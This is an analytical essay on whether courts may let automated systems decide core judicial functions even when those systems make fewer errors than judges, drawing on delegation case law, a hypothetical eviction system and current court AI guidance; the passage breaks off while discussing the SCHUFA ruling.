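# Why core judicial functions may not be delegated to automated systems, even when errors are rare

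## The claim and the terms it uses

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, and judges, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far that use may go. Much of the disagreement concerns mistakes, such as invented citations and biased predictions. A narrower dispute concerns what objections would remain if mistakes became rare. Some writers hold that only a human judge may perform the *core judicial functions*, however accurate a machine is. These are the tasks that define a court: finding disputed facts, interpreting the law and applying it to the facts, and ordering a binding outcome.

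The dispute can be illustrated with a hypothetical county that hears 2,000 contested eviction cases a year. In a typical case, a landlord sues to recover a flat from a tenant who has stopped paying rent. The tenant answers that the heating failed in November, that she told the landlord at once, and that the law lets tenants withhold rent while a home is unfit to live in. The landlord denies that she ever complained. The county's judges get 10% of these cases wrong, measured against what a panel of senior judges would conclude with the full record and unlimited time. A company offers the county a system that gets 5% wrong by the same measure. The system reads the filings and the hearing transcript, returns a decision within the hour and explains it in fluent prose. The county proposes to let the system's decision take effect as the court's judgment.

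The claim is that a court may not hand a core judicial function to an automated system, however rarely the system errs, because a duty or a right prohibits the handover and good results do not lift that prohibition. A decision-maker's *probability of error* is the share of its decisions that are wrong by a stated standard of correctness. The county's plan would halve this probability, but under the claim the county still may not go ahead.

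### Claims that resemble it

Many critics think that machines judge badly. Paar (2026), for example, argues that AI lacks the evaluative skill and the grasp of social context that judging requires. If so, the county has a good reason to turn the company away, but only as long as these defects show in the results. The eviction example assumes that they do not, or that they show less than the judges' own defects do.

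The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, distinguish their view from his by leaving open whether a machine could match human judgment. They argue that some decisions, including those that touch fundamental rights or use the state's coercive power, need a person who bears responsibility for them and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. They call these decisions the Non-Delegable Core, and hold that a machine cannot fill that person's role, however good its output. Other defenders base the claim on a deficiency in machines that need not cause errors. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a system that accurately predicts what a good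 judge would decide would be undesirable as a judge, because its output comes from correlations in legal texts and not from the kind of rationale that a valid decision requires.

The claim also does not depend on whether people dislike machine judges. Attitudes vary. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites research in which Black participants rated legitimacy and procedural justice higher than White and Hispanic participants did when AI had a part in a court's decision. A survey that found nine in ten tenants content with the eviction system would be evidence of public trust, but it would not show that the tenth tenant had no right to a judge.

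The claim also does more than describe current law. Stuff's *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026) notes that guidance for judges in the UK and elsewhere advises against using AI for core judicial functions, and many governments have endorsed some version of a right to human decision. The paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions. Only the right to exclude machines fully matches the claim. A legislature that adopted any of these rights could later repeal it, and the claim, if sound, would be a reason against the repeal.

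### From filing to judgment

An eviction suit, like most civil cases, moves through a court in stages. The landlord files a complaint. A clerk checks the form and the fee, gives the case a number and assigns it to a judge. The landlord must then have the papers delivered to the tenant. If she never answers, the landlord usually wins by default. Otherwise, the two sides exchange documents, such as the rent ledger and the tenant's text messages, and the judge rules on preliminary matters like a request for more time.

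At the hearing both sides testify, and the judge has to decide whom to believe about the complaint in November (fact-finding). The judge must then say what "unfit to live in" means (interpretation) and whether a winter without heating meets that description (application). Finally, the judge orders either that the tenant may stay or that she must leave by a certain date and pay a certain sum, and an officer will evict her if she refuses. The losing side can usually appeal.

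A machine could take on more or less of this. The possibilities form a ladder:

1. As a clerical tool, software numbers the filings, transcribes the hearing and translates the tenant's statement.
2. As a research aid, it finds earlier rulings on broken heating and summarises them.
3. As a drafter, it writes up the judgment after the judge has settled who wins and why.
4. As a proposer, it reads the record and recommends an outcome with reasons, and a judge signs or refuses.
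5. As the decision-maker, it issues the judgment, and no human considers the case first.

Not everyone means the same thing by "core judicial functions." Ferrari and colleagues use the term for legal research, drafting and the sorting of urgent cases, all of which courts already do partly with software. If the claim used the term that way, it would rule out even the use of a search engine. The claim should therefore be read in a narrower sense, in which the core functions are deciding the facts, the law and the order. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that an advisory committee of the New York courts draws much the same line, telling judges that they may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment.

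Machine output used for clerical work, research and drafting is ordinarily *decision support*, which a human judge uses but is free and able to reject. A judge is free to reject an output if no rule or superior requires its adoption, but is able to do so only with enough time, access to the case file and the competence to see what is wrong with the output. An *AI determination* is an outcome with legal force that a machine's output settles without human judgment, as when a system issues a judgment by itself. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no country in which AI has replaced human judges in this way, and Estonia's justice ministry has formally denied press reports that it was building a "robot judge".

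*Delegation* means passing the power to decide to another person or system. A judge can do this openly or by always adopting the other's proposals, so a proposed decision that a judge has signed may or may not have been delegated. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes habitual adoption likely. A judge who signs sixty proposed evictions in a morning and has never refused one has delegated the decision.

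A delegation is not lawful just because the recipient is more skilled than the delegator. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that administrative law has long limited the powers of government agencies, even where the agencies know more than the legislature and the courts.

### Weighing a risk and respecting a duty

Someone who objects to the county's plan might be making either of two quite different arguments.

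One argument is about risk. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A common way to combine them is to multiply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on risk. Let *H* be the average harm when a county judge decides an eviction wrongly, and *M* the average harm when the system does. The expected harm per case is then 0.10 × *H* with the judges and 0.05 × *M* with the system. The system's expected harm is greater only if *M* is more than twice *H*.

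That could happen if the system's errors repeatedly fell on the same kind of tenant, or if its polished reasons discouraged appeals that would have corrected wrong decisions. This objection is empirical, and the company can answer it with a better system or a better appeal process. If *M* turns out to equal *H*, the objection no longer holds, and the county goes from 200 wrong decisions a year to 100.

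The other argument is about duty. A moral theory is deontological if it judges choices as required, forbidden or permitted on grounds other than the total good they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts such theories with consequentialism, which judges choices by their outcomes. The conclusion of a deontological argument is that the county's plan is *impermissible* because a duty or a right rules it out, even if the expected results are good. If the plan were merely inadvisable, its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, and a change in the figures could make it acceptable. For example, a juror who sends a cleverer friend to deliberate in her place acts impermissibly because she has no authority to do so, even though the verdict may well improve.

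The same division appears in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (2023), by Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, Ugo Pagallo contrasts two United Nations rapporteurs. Philip Alston saw no issue of principle in a missile fired from a drone and asked only whether its specific use complied with the laws of war, as he would for any weapon. Christof Heyns asked whether anyone should ever permit fully automated lethal force. Simon Chesterman takes a similar position to Heyns on courts. He writes that judges who rely on opaque systems for matters like sentencing abdicate their function, "not because they may be incorrect but because they are illegitimate".

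Arguments about consequences and arguments about duty are easily confused, because a person can make either one while conceding that a machine is accurate. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, uses baseball as a test. Human umpires miscall about 8 percent of balls and strikes, and even critics of the automated strike zone admit that it does better. One of those critics replies that the game is better off with some missed calls than with changes nobody can foresee. That critic concedes accuracy but is still weighing consequences. Anyone defending the claim about courts has to go beyond saying that accuracy isn't everything and name the duty or right that the claim rests on.

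Which right the claim invokes matters, because rights are hard to apply to probabilities. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* treats this question as the basic difficulty for rights-based theories. According to a Stockholm University research summary, if rights against risk are as strict as rights against harm, most of what people do is forbidden, since most actions carry some risk to somebody.

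If the tenant's right were a right not to suffer a wrongful eviction decision, the county's judges would violate it more often than the system would, and respect for rights would be a reason to use the system. The claim therefore needs to rest on a right to have a person decide. The system infringes that right in every case it decides, including the 95 in 100 it decides correctly. Since the infringement does not depend on the probability of an error, Nozick's difficulty does not arise.

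Procedural law already has rules like this. A *structural error* is a defect in a court or trial that voids the result without proof that the result was wrong. If the judge in the eviction case had a financial stake in the landlord's business, the tenant would not have to show that an honest judge would have ruled for her. The two sides dispute whether the absence of a human judge is the same kind of defect.

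### Absolute bars and presumptions

"Impermissible" can mean forbidden absolutely or forbidden with exceptions. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with the view of other deontologists that such constraints can give way, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a prohibition that holds only up to a point a threshold constraint.

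Applied to courts, an absolute bar would forbid the eviction system from deciding any contested case, even in a county where every judge had resigned. A *presumption against AI determination* is a default rule that a human must decide unless there are contrary reasons of a specified kind and strength. It differs from ordinary weighing in two ways. First, some considerations never count. If cost is not on the list of permitted reasons, the county cannot overcome the presumption by showing that the system is cheap or that its next version will be cheaper. Second, the county bears the burden of showing that its reasons are strong enough, so a judge still decides the case when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced.

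Engin and colleagues argue for a Non-Delegable Core of decisions that automated systems may not make, however capable they are. The core is limited to decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A presumption against delegation can treat similar features as matters of degree. *Rights impact* is how gravely, and how reversibly, a decision affects a person's legal and human rights. *Substantive content* is how far a decision settles the merits by evaluation or discretion, rather than by procedure, clerical work or arithmetic.

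The eviction case scores high on both. A family that has lost its home may not get it back after a successful appeal, and deciding whether a home is "unfit to live in" requires evaluation. Adding up the unpaid rent from an agreed ledger has almost no substantive content, even though the sum may matter a great deal to the tenant. Stuff reports that some senior judges would consider AI for "low-stakes" or less complex cases, with precautions such as keeping a human judge in the loop. Their view also makes sense if we think in degrees, whereas under an absolute bar covering every core function, the size of the stakes would make no difference.

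### What language models changed

For decades, defenders of human judges had little need for an argument that would hold even if errors were rare, because they could point to errors or missing reasons. The legal programs of the 1980s applied rules that researchers had coded by hand, and Chesterman says they failed because legal rules are rarely clear enough, and facts rarely settled enough, for that approach. Later statistical tools predicted how a court would rule but did not produce reasoned judgments.

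Large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in vast bodies of writing, have made that shortcut unsafe. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and judged that any lawyer would find its short opinions coherent and familiar. They had started from the idea that such models might one day serve as "cheap, accurate, and tireless adjudicators". *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a later experiment on which state's law governs a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 percent of the time. The American Arbitration Association has also developed an AI platform for private disputes and promises faster and much cheaper decisions. The eviction system is still imaginary, but opponents of machine judging now have to take its low error rate seriously as a premise.

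An error rate depends on what counts as an error. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as the experiment's designers read it. Posner and Saran warn that some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion, since one of the two legal tests was a flexible standard. Some cases are also so close that neither outcome would be an error, so the probability of error gives no reason to prefer a human or an automated judge. Posner still prefers a human in such cases. "I want a human to flip the coin," he said in an April 2026 lecture, because people could then argue about it, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

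## Core judicial functions and the rules against giving them away

Judges delegated their work to other people long before automated systems existed. In 1898 a Mississippi appeal court reviewed a murder trial whose judge had left the courthouse to visit a sick friend and had appointed a lawyer to preside instead. Iuliano (2023), in *The Judicial Nondelegation Doctrine*, reports that the court struck down the arrangement as an abdication of judicial power, a ground that applies no matter how well the lawyer presided. Other courts were less strict, and in 1884 an Indiana court refused a retrial even though a lawyer had heard the evidence and received the verdict while the judge was out of the courtroom.

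Cases like these are a good source for a definition of "core judicial function" because the judges who decided them had no view about AI to defend.

### A delegate cannot delegate

The general rule is that a delegate cannot delegate, which lawyers usually put in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*. A delegate here is anyone who holds a power because someone else conferred it. If a legislature gives a housing tribunal the power to decide evictions and the tribunal passes that power on, the decision is made by someone the legislature never chose.

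In Canadian administrative law the maxim works as a presumption. *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a note by the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes, explains it, drawing mainly on a 2015 case, *Morton v. Canada*. The presumption applies to decisions that involve significant discretion or independent judgment, but not to purely administrative acts. A statute rebuts it by authorising the delegation, expressly or by implication. Even then, a court may ask whether the delegation was proper, which requires standards, rules and conditions that limit what the recipient can do with the power.

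Suppose a Canadian tribunal heard the eviction cases from the earlier example. It could let software number the filings without triggering the presumption. If it let the software decide whether the tenant had complained about the heating in November, the presumption would apply, and the tribunal would need to identify a statute that allowed this. A statute that assigned eviction decisions to software would probably fail the further requirement of guidance if it gave no criteria, but it might pass if it gave detailed ones.

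The maxim protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker. The tenant therefore has a strong objection if the tribunal quietly gives her case to the company's system, but a much weaker one if the legislature has told the tribunal to do so.

### An arbitrator in Quebec

In April 2026, a Quebec Superior Court judge applied similar reasoning to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A care residence in Montreal claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the local health authority for a period when it had places available and no residents. The parties' agreement gave the residence 90 days to file a notice of dispute, but it filed almost three years after the authority's final refusal. An arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, heard half a day of argument about the deadline and dismissed the claim.

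None of the authorities cited in the arbitrator's award existed. They included a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. The court decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Apart from sections that summarised the parties' positions, the award had no other legal support.

Justice Martin Sheehan could not annul the award for being wrong, because Quebec law bars courts from reviewing the merits of an arbitration. The closed list of grounds for annulment does not mention the use of AI, but it includes failure to follow the agreed procedure, and Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that arbitrator to decide. He gave other reasons why an arbitrator may not delegate the decision. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and the public must be able to trust the process. Writing out reasons is also a check on the decision,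 since people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was mistaken. He added that arbitrators may still use researchers, clerks and translators and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the writing.

The Quebec Superior Court's ruling relies at least as much on the parties' right to the arbitrator they picked as on the delegation maxim, which it quotes once, from a 2001 Supreme Court of Canada case about an inquiry committee. Torkin Manes overstates the maxim's role by presenting the ruling as an application of it. Litigants in an ordinary court do not choose their judge, so the reasoning about the parties' choice does not carry over to the eviction case.

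The ruling also gives only limited support to the view that accuracy is irrelevant. Sheehan inferred the delegation, on the balance of probabilities, from the invented authorities. A better system would have cited real cases, and the parties might never have suspected the delegation. Sheehan also asked whether the breach had affected the outcome, and annulled the award partly because it probably had. He left open whether a correct decision might survive the same breach on an ordinary appeal.

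### Magistrates, special masters and probation officers

American law has a much larger body of cases on what judges may delegate. The US Constitution vests "the judicial Power" in the Supreme Court and the lower courts that Congress creates, whose judges have life tenure and a salary that nobody may reduce. Yet these judges constantly share their power with others. Magistrates, junior judicial officers appointed by federal trial judges for fixed terms, rule on motions. Special masters, appointed by a court for a particular case, handle a defined part of it. Probation officers set the schedule on which offenders repay their victims, and therapists decide when a parent may see a child again.

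Iuliano collected 1,355 federal and state rulings from 1789 to 2021 on whether delegating judicial functions was constitutional. He found that no single principle explains them all, though two tests recur.

Under the *ultimate authority* test, a judge may delegate almost anything as long as the losing party can bring the matter back to the judge. The Nebraska Supreme Court used this test to uphold an order that let a child's father decide whether the mother could visit at all, because she could still apply to the court. Iuliano objects that most people never appeal and the poor can seldom afford to, so the first decision is final for nearly everyone. A tenant with two weeks to find somewhere to live would have much the same difficulty appealing.

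The other test is whether the task is a core judicial function. Iuliano thinks the Utah Supreme Court best described these functions in a 1998 case. The court listed the power to hear and determine disputes between parties, the authority to enforce judgments, and whatever else is necessary to protect the integrity of the judicial branch. It left out tasks that only assist a court, such as holding fact-finding hearings and making recommendations, because a judge can review the results.

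### A jury chosen by the wrong official

The clearest American example of a result voided because a judge delegated a judicial function is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gomez v. United States* (1989). Federal prosecutors in New York had charged Jose Gomez, Diego Chavez-Tesina and nine others in a cocaine conspiracy. The trial judge assigned a magistrate to select the jury, and defence lawyers objected. The magistrate telephoned the judge, noted the objections and went ahead, questioning the prospective jurors, describing the charges and explaining the presumption of innocence.

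Eight days later the lawyers objected again, this time to the judge, who overruled them but offered to review any of the magistrate's rulings afresh. The lawyers did not challenge any particular juror. The jury convicted, and the judge sentenced Gomez to ten years in prison and Chavez-Tesina to twenty. On appeal both men argued only that a magistrate had no power to select the jury, without claiming that this one had chosen a biased jury or done the job badly.

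The case turned on the Federal Magistrates Act of 1968, which lets judges assign magistrates certain listed tasks and "such additional duties as are not inconsistent with the Constitution and laws". Read literally, as Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out for a unanimous Court, those words could cover anything from supervising repairs to the courthouse wiring to presiding over a felony trial. He read them in light of the tasks that Congress had listed, which it had graded by importance:

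- A magistrate may decide most pretrial matters, such as disputes over the exchange of documents, and the judge steps in only if the ruling is clearly wrong or contrary to law.
- On motions that could dispose of a case, or exclude evidence from a criminal trial, the magistrate only recommends, and the judge decides afresh any point to which a party objects.
- A magistrate may conduct a whole civil trial or a trial for a minor crime, but only if the parties consent (in a criminal case, the defendant).

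Felony trials are not on the list. Stevens concluded that Congress had withheld them, and that this includes jury selection because it is a critical stage of the trial.

The judge's offer of review did not make the delegation permissible. Whoever selects a jury has to watch faces and gestures as well as listen to answers, and a transcript preserves only the words. Questioning the jurors a second time might put them on the defensive and create new prejudices. It would also use up the time the delegation was supposed to save.

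The government then argued that any error was harmless. Under the harmless-error rule, an appeal court lets a conviction stand if a mistake at trial made no difference to the result, and the defendants had not alleged that this one did. The Court refused to apply the rule and overturned the convictions without requiring anyone to show that a different official would have picked different jurors. The right to an impartial judge and jury is one of the few whose violation courts never treat as harmless, and Stevens called the right to have a person with jurisdiction preside over every critical stage "equally basic".

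The claim about AI would have to work this way, and *Gomez* shows that the law already accepts a rule of that form. It does not show that the law requires a human. The magistrate was a human, and almost certainly a lawyer, but lacked permission from Congress. The Court expressly declined to say whether the Constitution would have stopped Congress from giving that permission. It also limited its ruling on harmless error to felony cases in which the defendant had objected and no judge had meaningfully reviewed the magistrate's work.

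### What consent changed

Two years later, in *Peretz v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the same question in a case where the defense had consented. A judge had asked the lawyer for a man accused of importing heroin whether there was any objection to a magistrate overseeing jury selection, and the lawyer replied, "I would love the opportunity." The defendant was convicted and appealed, relying on *Gomez*. The Court ruled against him by five votes to four.

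Stevens wrote the majority opinion in this case too. He reasoned that the defendant's consent removed any serious constitutional doubt the Court would need to avoid, and meant that no one was losing an important right against his will. Magistrates could already run entire civil trials with the parties' consent, and he considered selecting a felony jury with consent a task of comparable weight.

A harder problem was that a defendant may not be able to waive the constitutional rules about judges, because they protect the independence of the courts as well as the individual defendant. Stevens replied that the arrangement did not threaten the courts' independence, because trial judges appoint and remove magistrates, decide whether to use one, and decide whether to swear in the jury the magistrate has selected. Thurgood Marshall, one of the four dissenters, read the "additional duties" as administrative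 and "quasi-judicial" tasks meant to free judges to conduct trials, as quoted in Fields's *Consent Cannot Control*. The Supreme Court later went further, holding in *Gonzalez v. United States* (2008) that a lawyer's consent is enough without the defendant's own.

*Peretz* depended on supervision as well as consent, and the county's plan has no equivalent supervision. No judge would decide whether to use the system in a particular case, and no judge would have to adopt its decision before an officer came to the tenant's door. A later section discusses consent as a general ground for accepting a machine's decision.

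### Iuliano's proposal

Iuliano thinks courts should abandon both existing tests. He argues that judges cannot apply the core-functions test consistently. In 2017 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a psychiatrist decide whether an offender had to enter mental health treatment. That same year it struck down an order that let a probation officer decide whether another offender had to enter drug treatment, calling that decision a core judicial function.

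Iuliano would borrow a rule from the case law on legislatures. When Congress or a state legislature hands power to an agency, courts ask whether it has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Under Iuliano's version, a judge must set a reasonable, bounded range of outcomes and list definite factors for choosing among them. An order for a social worker to "determine a mother's visitation rights" fails this test, because different social workers would reach very different results. An order passes if it allows weekly visits as long as the mother stays in a drug treatment programme and makes progress there, because the judge has made the decision and the social worker checks whether the condition holds.

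Iuliano's proposal explains why a court may let an official fill in the details of an order, but it would allow a good deal in the eviction cases. A judge could instruct the company's system to choose between eviction and dismissal, and to dismiss if the heating was off for more than ten days and the tenant told the landlord. That instruction seems to meet both of his requirements. Yet the parties disagree about whether the tenant told the landlord, and whoever resolves that dispute decides the case. Iuliano also counts it as a virtue of his test that different recipients of the same instruction would reach similar results, and a program that gave the same answer every time would do well by that measure. He wrote about human recipients and did not address machines, but neither requirement excludes them.

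### The definition, and four tests of it

The older law supports a definition that is narrower than Utah's list and stricter than Iuliano's test. A core judicial function is a task that *settles*, with binding force for the parties to a dispute, what happened between them, what the law means and how it applies to them, or what one of them must do. An answer settles a question if it stands unless someone with the power to review it sets it aside. Even a persuasive recommendation does not settle a question if the person who receives it still has to decide.

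The definition drops Utah's final item, since "whatever is necessary to protect the judicial branch" could cover almost anything. It covers ordering a judgment but not carrying it out, so the officer who changes the locks is not acting as a judge. It keeps fact-finding, although the American sources are mixed on it. Utah treats a fact-finding hearing as mere assistance, which is right if the person who holds it only reports to a judge who can check the report. But *Gomez* shows that when the work consists of watching people and deciding whether to believe them, a later reader has little to check the report against.

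A law clerk's draft judgment falls outside the definition. The clerk may write every word, but nothing binds the parties until the judge adopts it. (A judge who signs without reading is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

A jury's verdict is a core judicial function. Jurors make binding findings of fact, although they are not judges and many have no legal training. The judge has not delegated this task to them, because the law gives it to them directly. So core judicial functions are not reserved for professional judges, and skill at judging cannot be what entitles someone to perform them. That counts against the company's case for its system. It also means that defenders of human judges need a further reason why the law can give a core function to jurors but not to a machine.

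A court-appointed expert who inspects a boiler and reports that it failed in November is giving evidence, which the judge can reject. If the court's order made the report conclusive, the expert would be deciding part of the case. Some decisions that courts have upheld look wrong by this standard. A California court approved an order under which visits between a parent and child would resume once a therapist found it appropriate. If the therapist's view was final, the therapist was deciding what the parent could do, which the definition counts as a core function whatever the court called it.

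Scheduling is normally outside the definition. In MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, the retired federal judge Katherine Forrest mentions it as a simple task that takes up a lot of judges' time and that courts might give to AI. Choosing Tuesday over Thursday for a hearing does not decide any part of a dispute between landlord and tenant. But a ruling about time can, as when the Quebec arbitrator decided only that a notice was late and so ended a claim for more than a million dollars. The test is how the ruling affects the parties, whatever it is called. How much discretion a ruling requires is a separate question, discussed later.

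### How official texts draw the line

Governments and court administrations have begun to write rules about AI. Many of these rules protect roughly this set of tasks, but their legal force varies widely.

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 matches the definition most closely. It reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. It binds Italian courts and has no exception for accurate systems. Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025, issued by the council that oversees the country's courts, is also binding. It permits generative AI as an aid but forbids its use as an independent decision-maker without a judge's review.

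The European Union's AI Act states that final judicial decisions must remain human only in recital 61, which is part of the preamble. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty by itself. The binding text, in Annex III, classes as "high-risk" the AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The makers and users of these systems must meet requirements on matters like documentation and human oversight, but the requirements do not reserve any function to a judge. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, and EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

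In a 2022 policy opinion for lower courts, which is not a statute, China's Supreme People's Court said that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which the Quebec Superior Court cites, no judge may delegate decisions to a clerk, an assistant or a computer program, whatever their capabilities. Both texts rule out the argument that a better machine would change matters, but neither gives a reason.

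In the United States, the main federal text is advisory. A letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) describes interim guidance sent to all federal judges in July 2025. The guidance warns judges against "delegating core judicial functions to AI", which include deciding cases, but the letter calls the guidance's contents suggestions. The judiciary has not published the guidance. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the task force behind it, expects further work within a year, according to a Reuters report relayed in InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). Some local rules are more direct. The DC Courts' *Guide to Artificial Intelligence* tells court staff that they must "never delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool", and Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* describes judicial authority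 as "vested solely in judicial officers".

Other texts give general direction more than rules. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, commits the judiciary to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts call for human oversight.

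Such wide agreement is some evidence that the people who run courts share an intuition, but poor evidence that the intuition is correct. Many of these officials are judges with an interest in the answer. Most of the texts also address invented citations, bias and leaks, so someone could accept nearly all of them as sensible precautions against bad software, to be reconsidered once the software is good.

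### Is "core" circular, or just old?

A sceptic can make a more basic objection, that the reasoning is circular. It says only courts may perform the core functions because they are core, but it also defines them as core because only courts may perform them. A defender could avoid the circle by pointing to what judges have always done, but the list would then only record habits, which can change.

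American history gives this complaint some support. Before 1968, officials called commissioners, who often were not lawyers, tried petty federal offences for a fee. When Congress proposed to replace them with magistrates who could try somewhat more serious cases, a senior Justice Department lawyer told a Senate committee that this would be unconstitutional even if the defendant agreed. Congress did it anyway, and by 1979 magistrates could preside over civil jury trials with the parties' consent. *Gomez* records that Congress was partly writing into law what courts had already tried out. Anyone who had used 1967 practice to define what could be delegated would have had to revise the definition twice in twelve years.

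The best reply is to define the functions by what they do to the parties, as the definition above does without mentioning judges or tradition. What makes a body a court is that it settles disputed facts, points of law and outcomes with binding force, whoever sits on it and whatever its founders call it. On this definition, the changes since 1968 altered who performed the functions and under what supervision, but not the functions themselves. Iuliano's conflicting cases also look less damaging, because the judge in each had already imposed the sentence and the dispute was over how much of the remaining detail someone else could fill in. Even if the limit on delegation is unclear in such cases, it is clear enough to show that the eviction system exceeds it.

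A definition of the core functions that doesn't specify who must perform them cannot show that a human must. The law on delegation doesn't settle this either, because most of it concerns whether delegation is permitted, and a legislature can usually permit it. Even Iuliano's constitutional doctrine applies only where someone who holds judicial power gives it away. If a legislature set up the eviction system itself and never involved a judge, there would be no judicial delegation in his sense, though the tenant might have other constitutional objections. To show that the legislature was doing something impermissible, and not merely unusual, a defender of human judges would need an argument about what the tenant is owed.

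## When assistance becomes delegation

Suppose the county drops its plan to let the system issue judgments. Instead, the system reads each eviction file and drafts a judgment with reasons, which a judge approves, edits or refuses. The county calls this decision support. The rules against delegation allow it if the judges actually decide the cases. Otherwise the system still decides the tenant's case, as it would have under the original plan, but the judgment carries a judge's name.

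### Three tests

A signature is weak evidence of who decided a case, although checking who signed is the easiest test to apply. A judge can sign sixty drafts without reading them. A judge can also decide a case without anyone signing the judgment, for example by announcing from the bench that the tenant may stay and explaining why, after which the court's software turns the transcript into a judgment and issues it under an electronic seal. There is still a good reason to require a signature, which is that it identifies who must answer for the judgment.

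Under a second test, a decision counts as delegated if the judge could not have decided otherwise. This covers a judge who has only ninety seconds for each file, but not one who has a free afternoon, the whole file and thirty years' experience of housing law, and who signs without looking because the system is usually right.

Some judges who did decide also fail the second test. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done anything else, provided that whatever would have stopped them from acting differently never intervened. Suppose the county's software blocks any judgment that departs from the draft. A judge who doesn't know this reads the file, believes the tenant and rules in the tenant's favor, as the draft happens to recommend. The judge could not have ruled the other way, but her own assessment produced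 the judgment.

A third test is whose reasons explain the outcome. If the tenant lost because the judge disbelieved her, the judge decided the case, but if she lost because the system's draft rejected her account and the judge went along, the system decided it. This test gives the right answer in the last two cases, but it can fail when a judge relies on someone else's reasons. A trial judge may follow a higher court's reading of "unfit to live in" while privately thinking it mistaken. The higher court's reasons then explain the result, even though the trial judge has not delegated the decision.

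Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose the system condenses a 300-page file into two pages and leaves out the text message in which the tenant reported the broken heating. The judge reads the summary carefully, finds no evidence of a complaint and orders the eviction. She did all the reasoning herself, but the omission determined the outcome. It is also difficult to tell from written reasons whether the judge did the thinking behind them. Reasons she writes herself show some of her thinking, but a fluent machine draft reads the same whether or not she studied it.

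The second and third tests work better together, because a judge can either lose the power to decide or leave it unused. A machine's output is decision support only if the judge could have rejected it and did form her own view of each disputed point, using material she could check. By this standard, the county with the silent block has delegated even though the judge decided this case, since its software can still block a ruling in any future case. The trial judge who follows a higher court has not delegated, because she is bound by law rather than by the machine. The standard also allows a judge to change her mind because a draft contained an argument she had missed, just as she may after hearing a lawyer.

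### Two rulings on scores

Courts have had to decide how much influence is too much, mostly in disputes about numerical scores.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence of six years in prison and five years of supervision. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he was convicted of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the judge cited them. Loomis objected that he could not check the program's method because its maker kept it as a trade secret. He also argued that the scores denied him an individualised sentence and took account of his sex.

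The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could see his own scores and his answers to the questionnaire, and the court thought that was enough. It accepted that a sentence would raise constitutional problems if the score were "the determinative factor", but the trial judge had explained that other factors independently supported Loomis's sentence and that it would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court required written warnings about the tool's limits. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

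Only the judge can apply that distinction, and the judge may get it wrong. People often misjudge what influenced them, and a judge can easily say afterwards that the score made no difference. The Wisconsin warnings may not help much either. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) showed fifty past cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries. The warnings changed the participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail.

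The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

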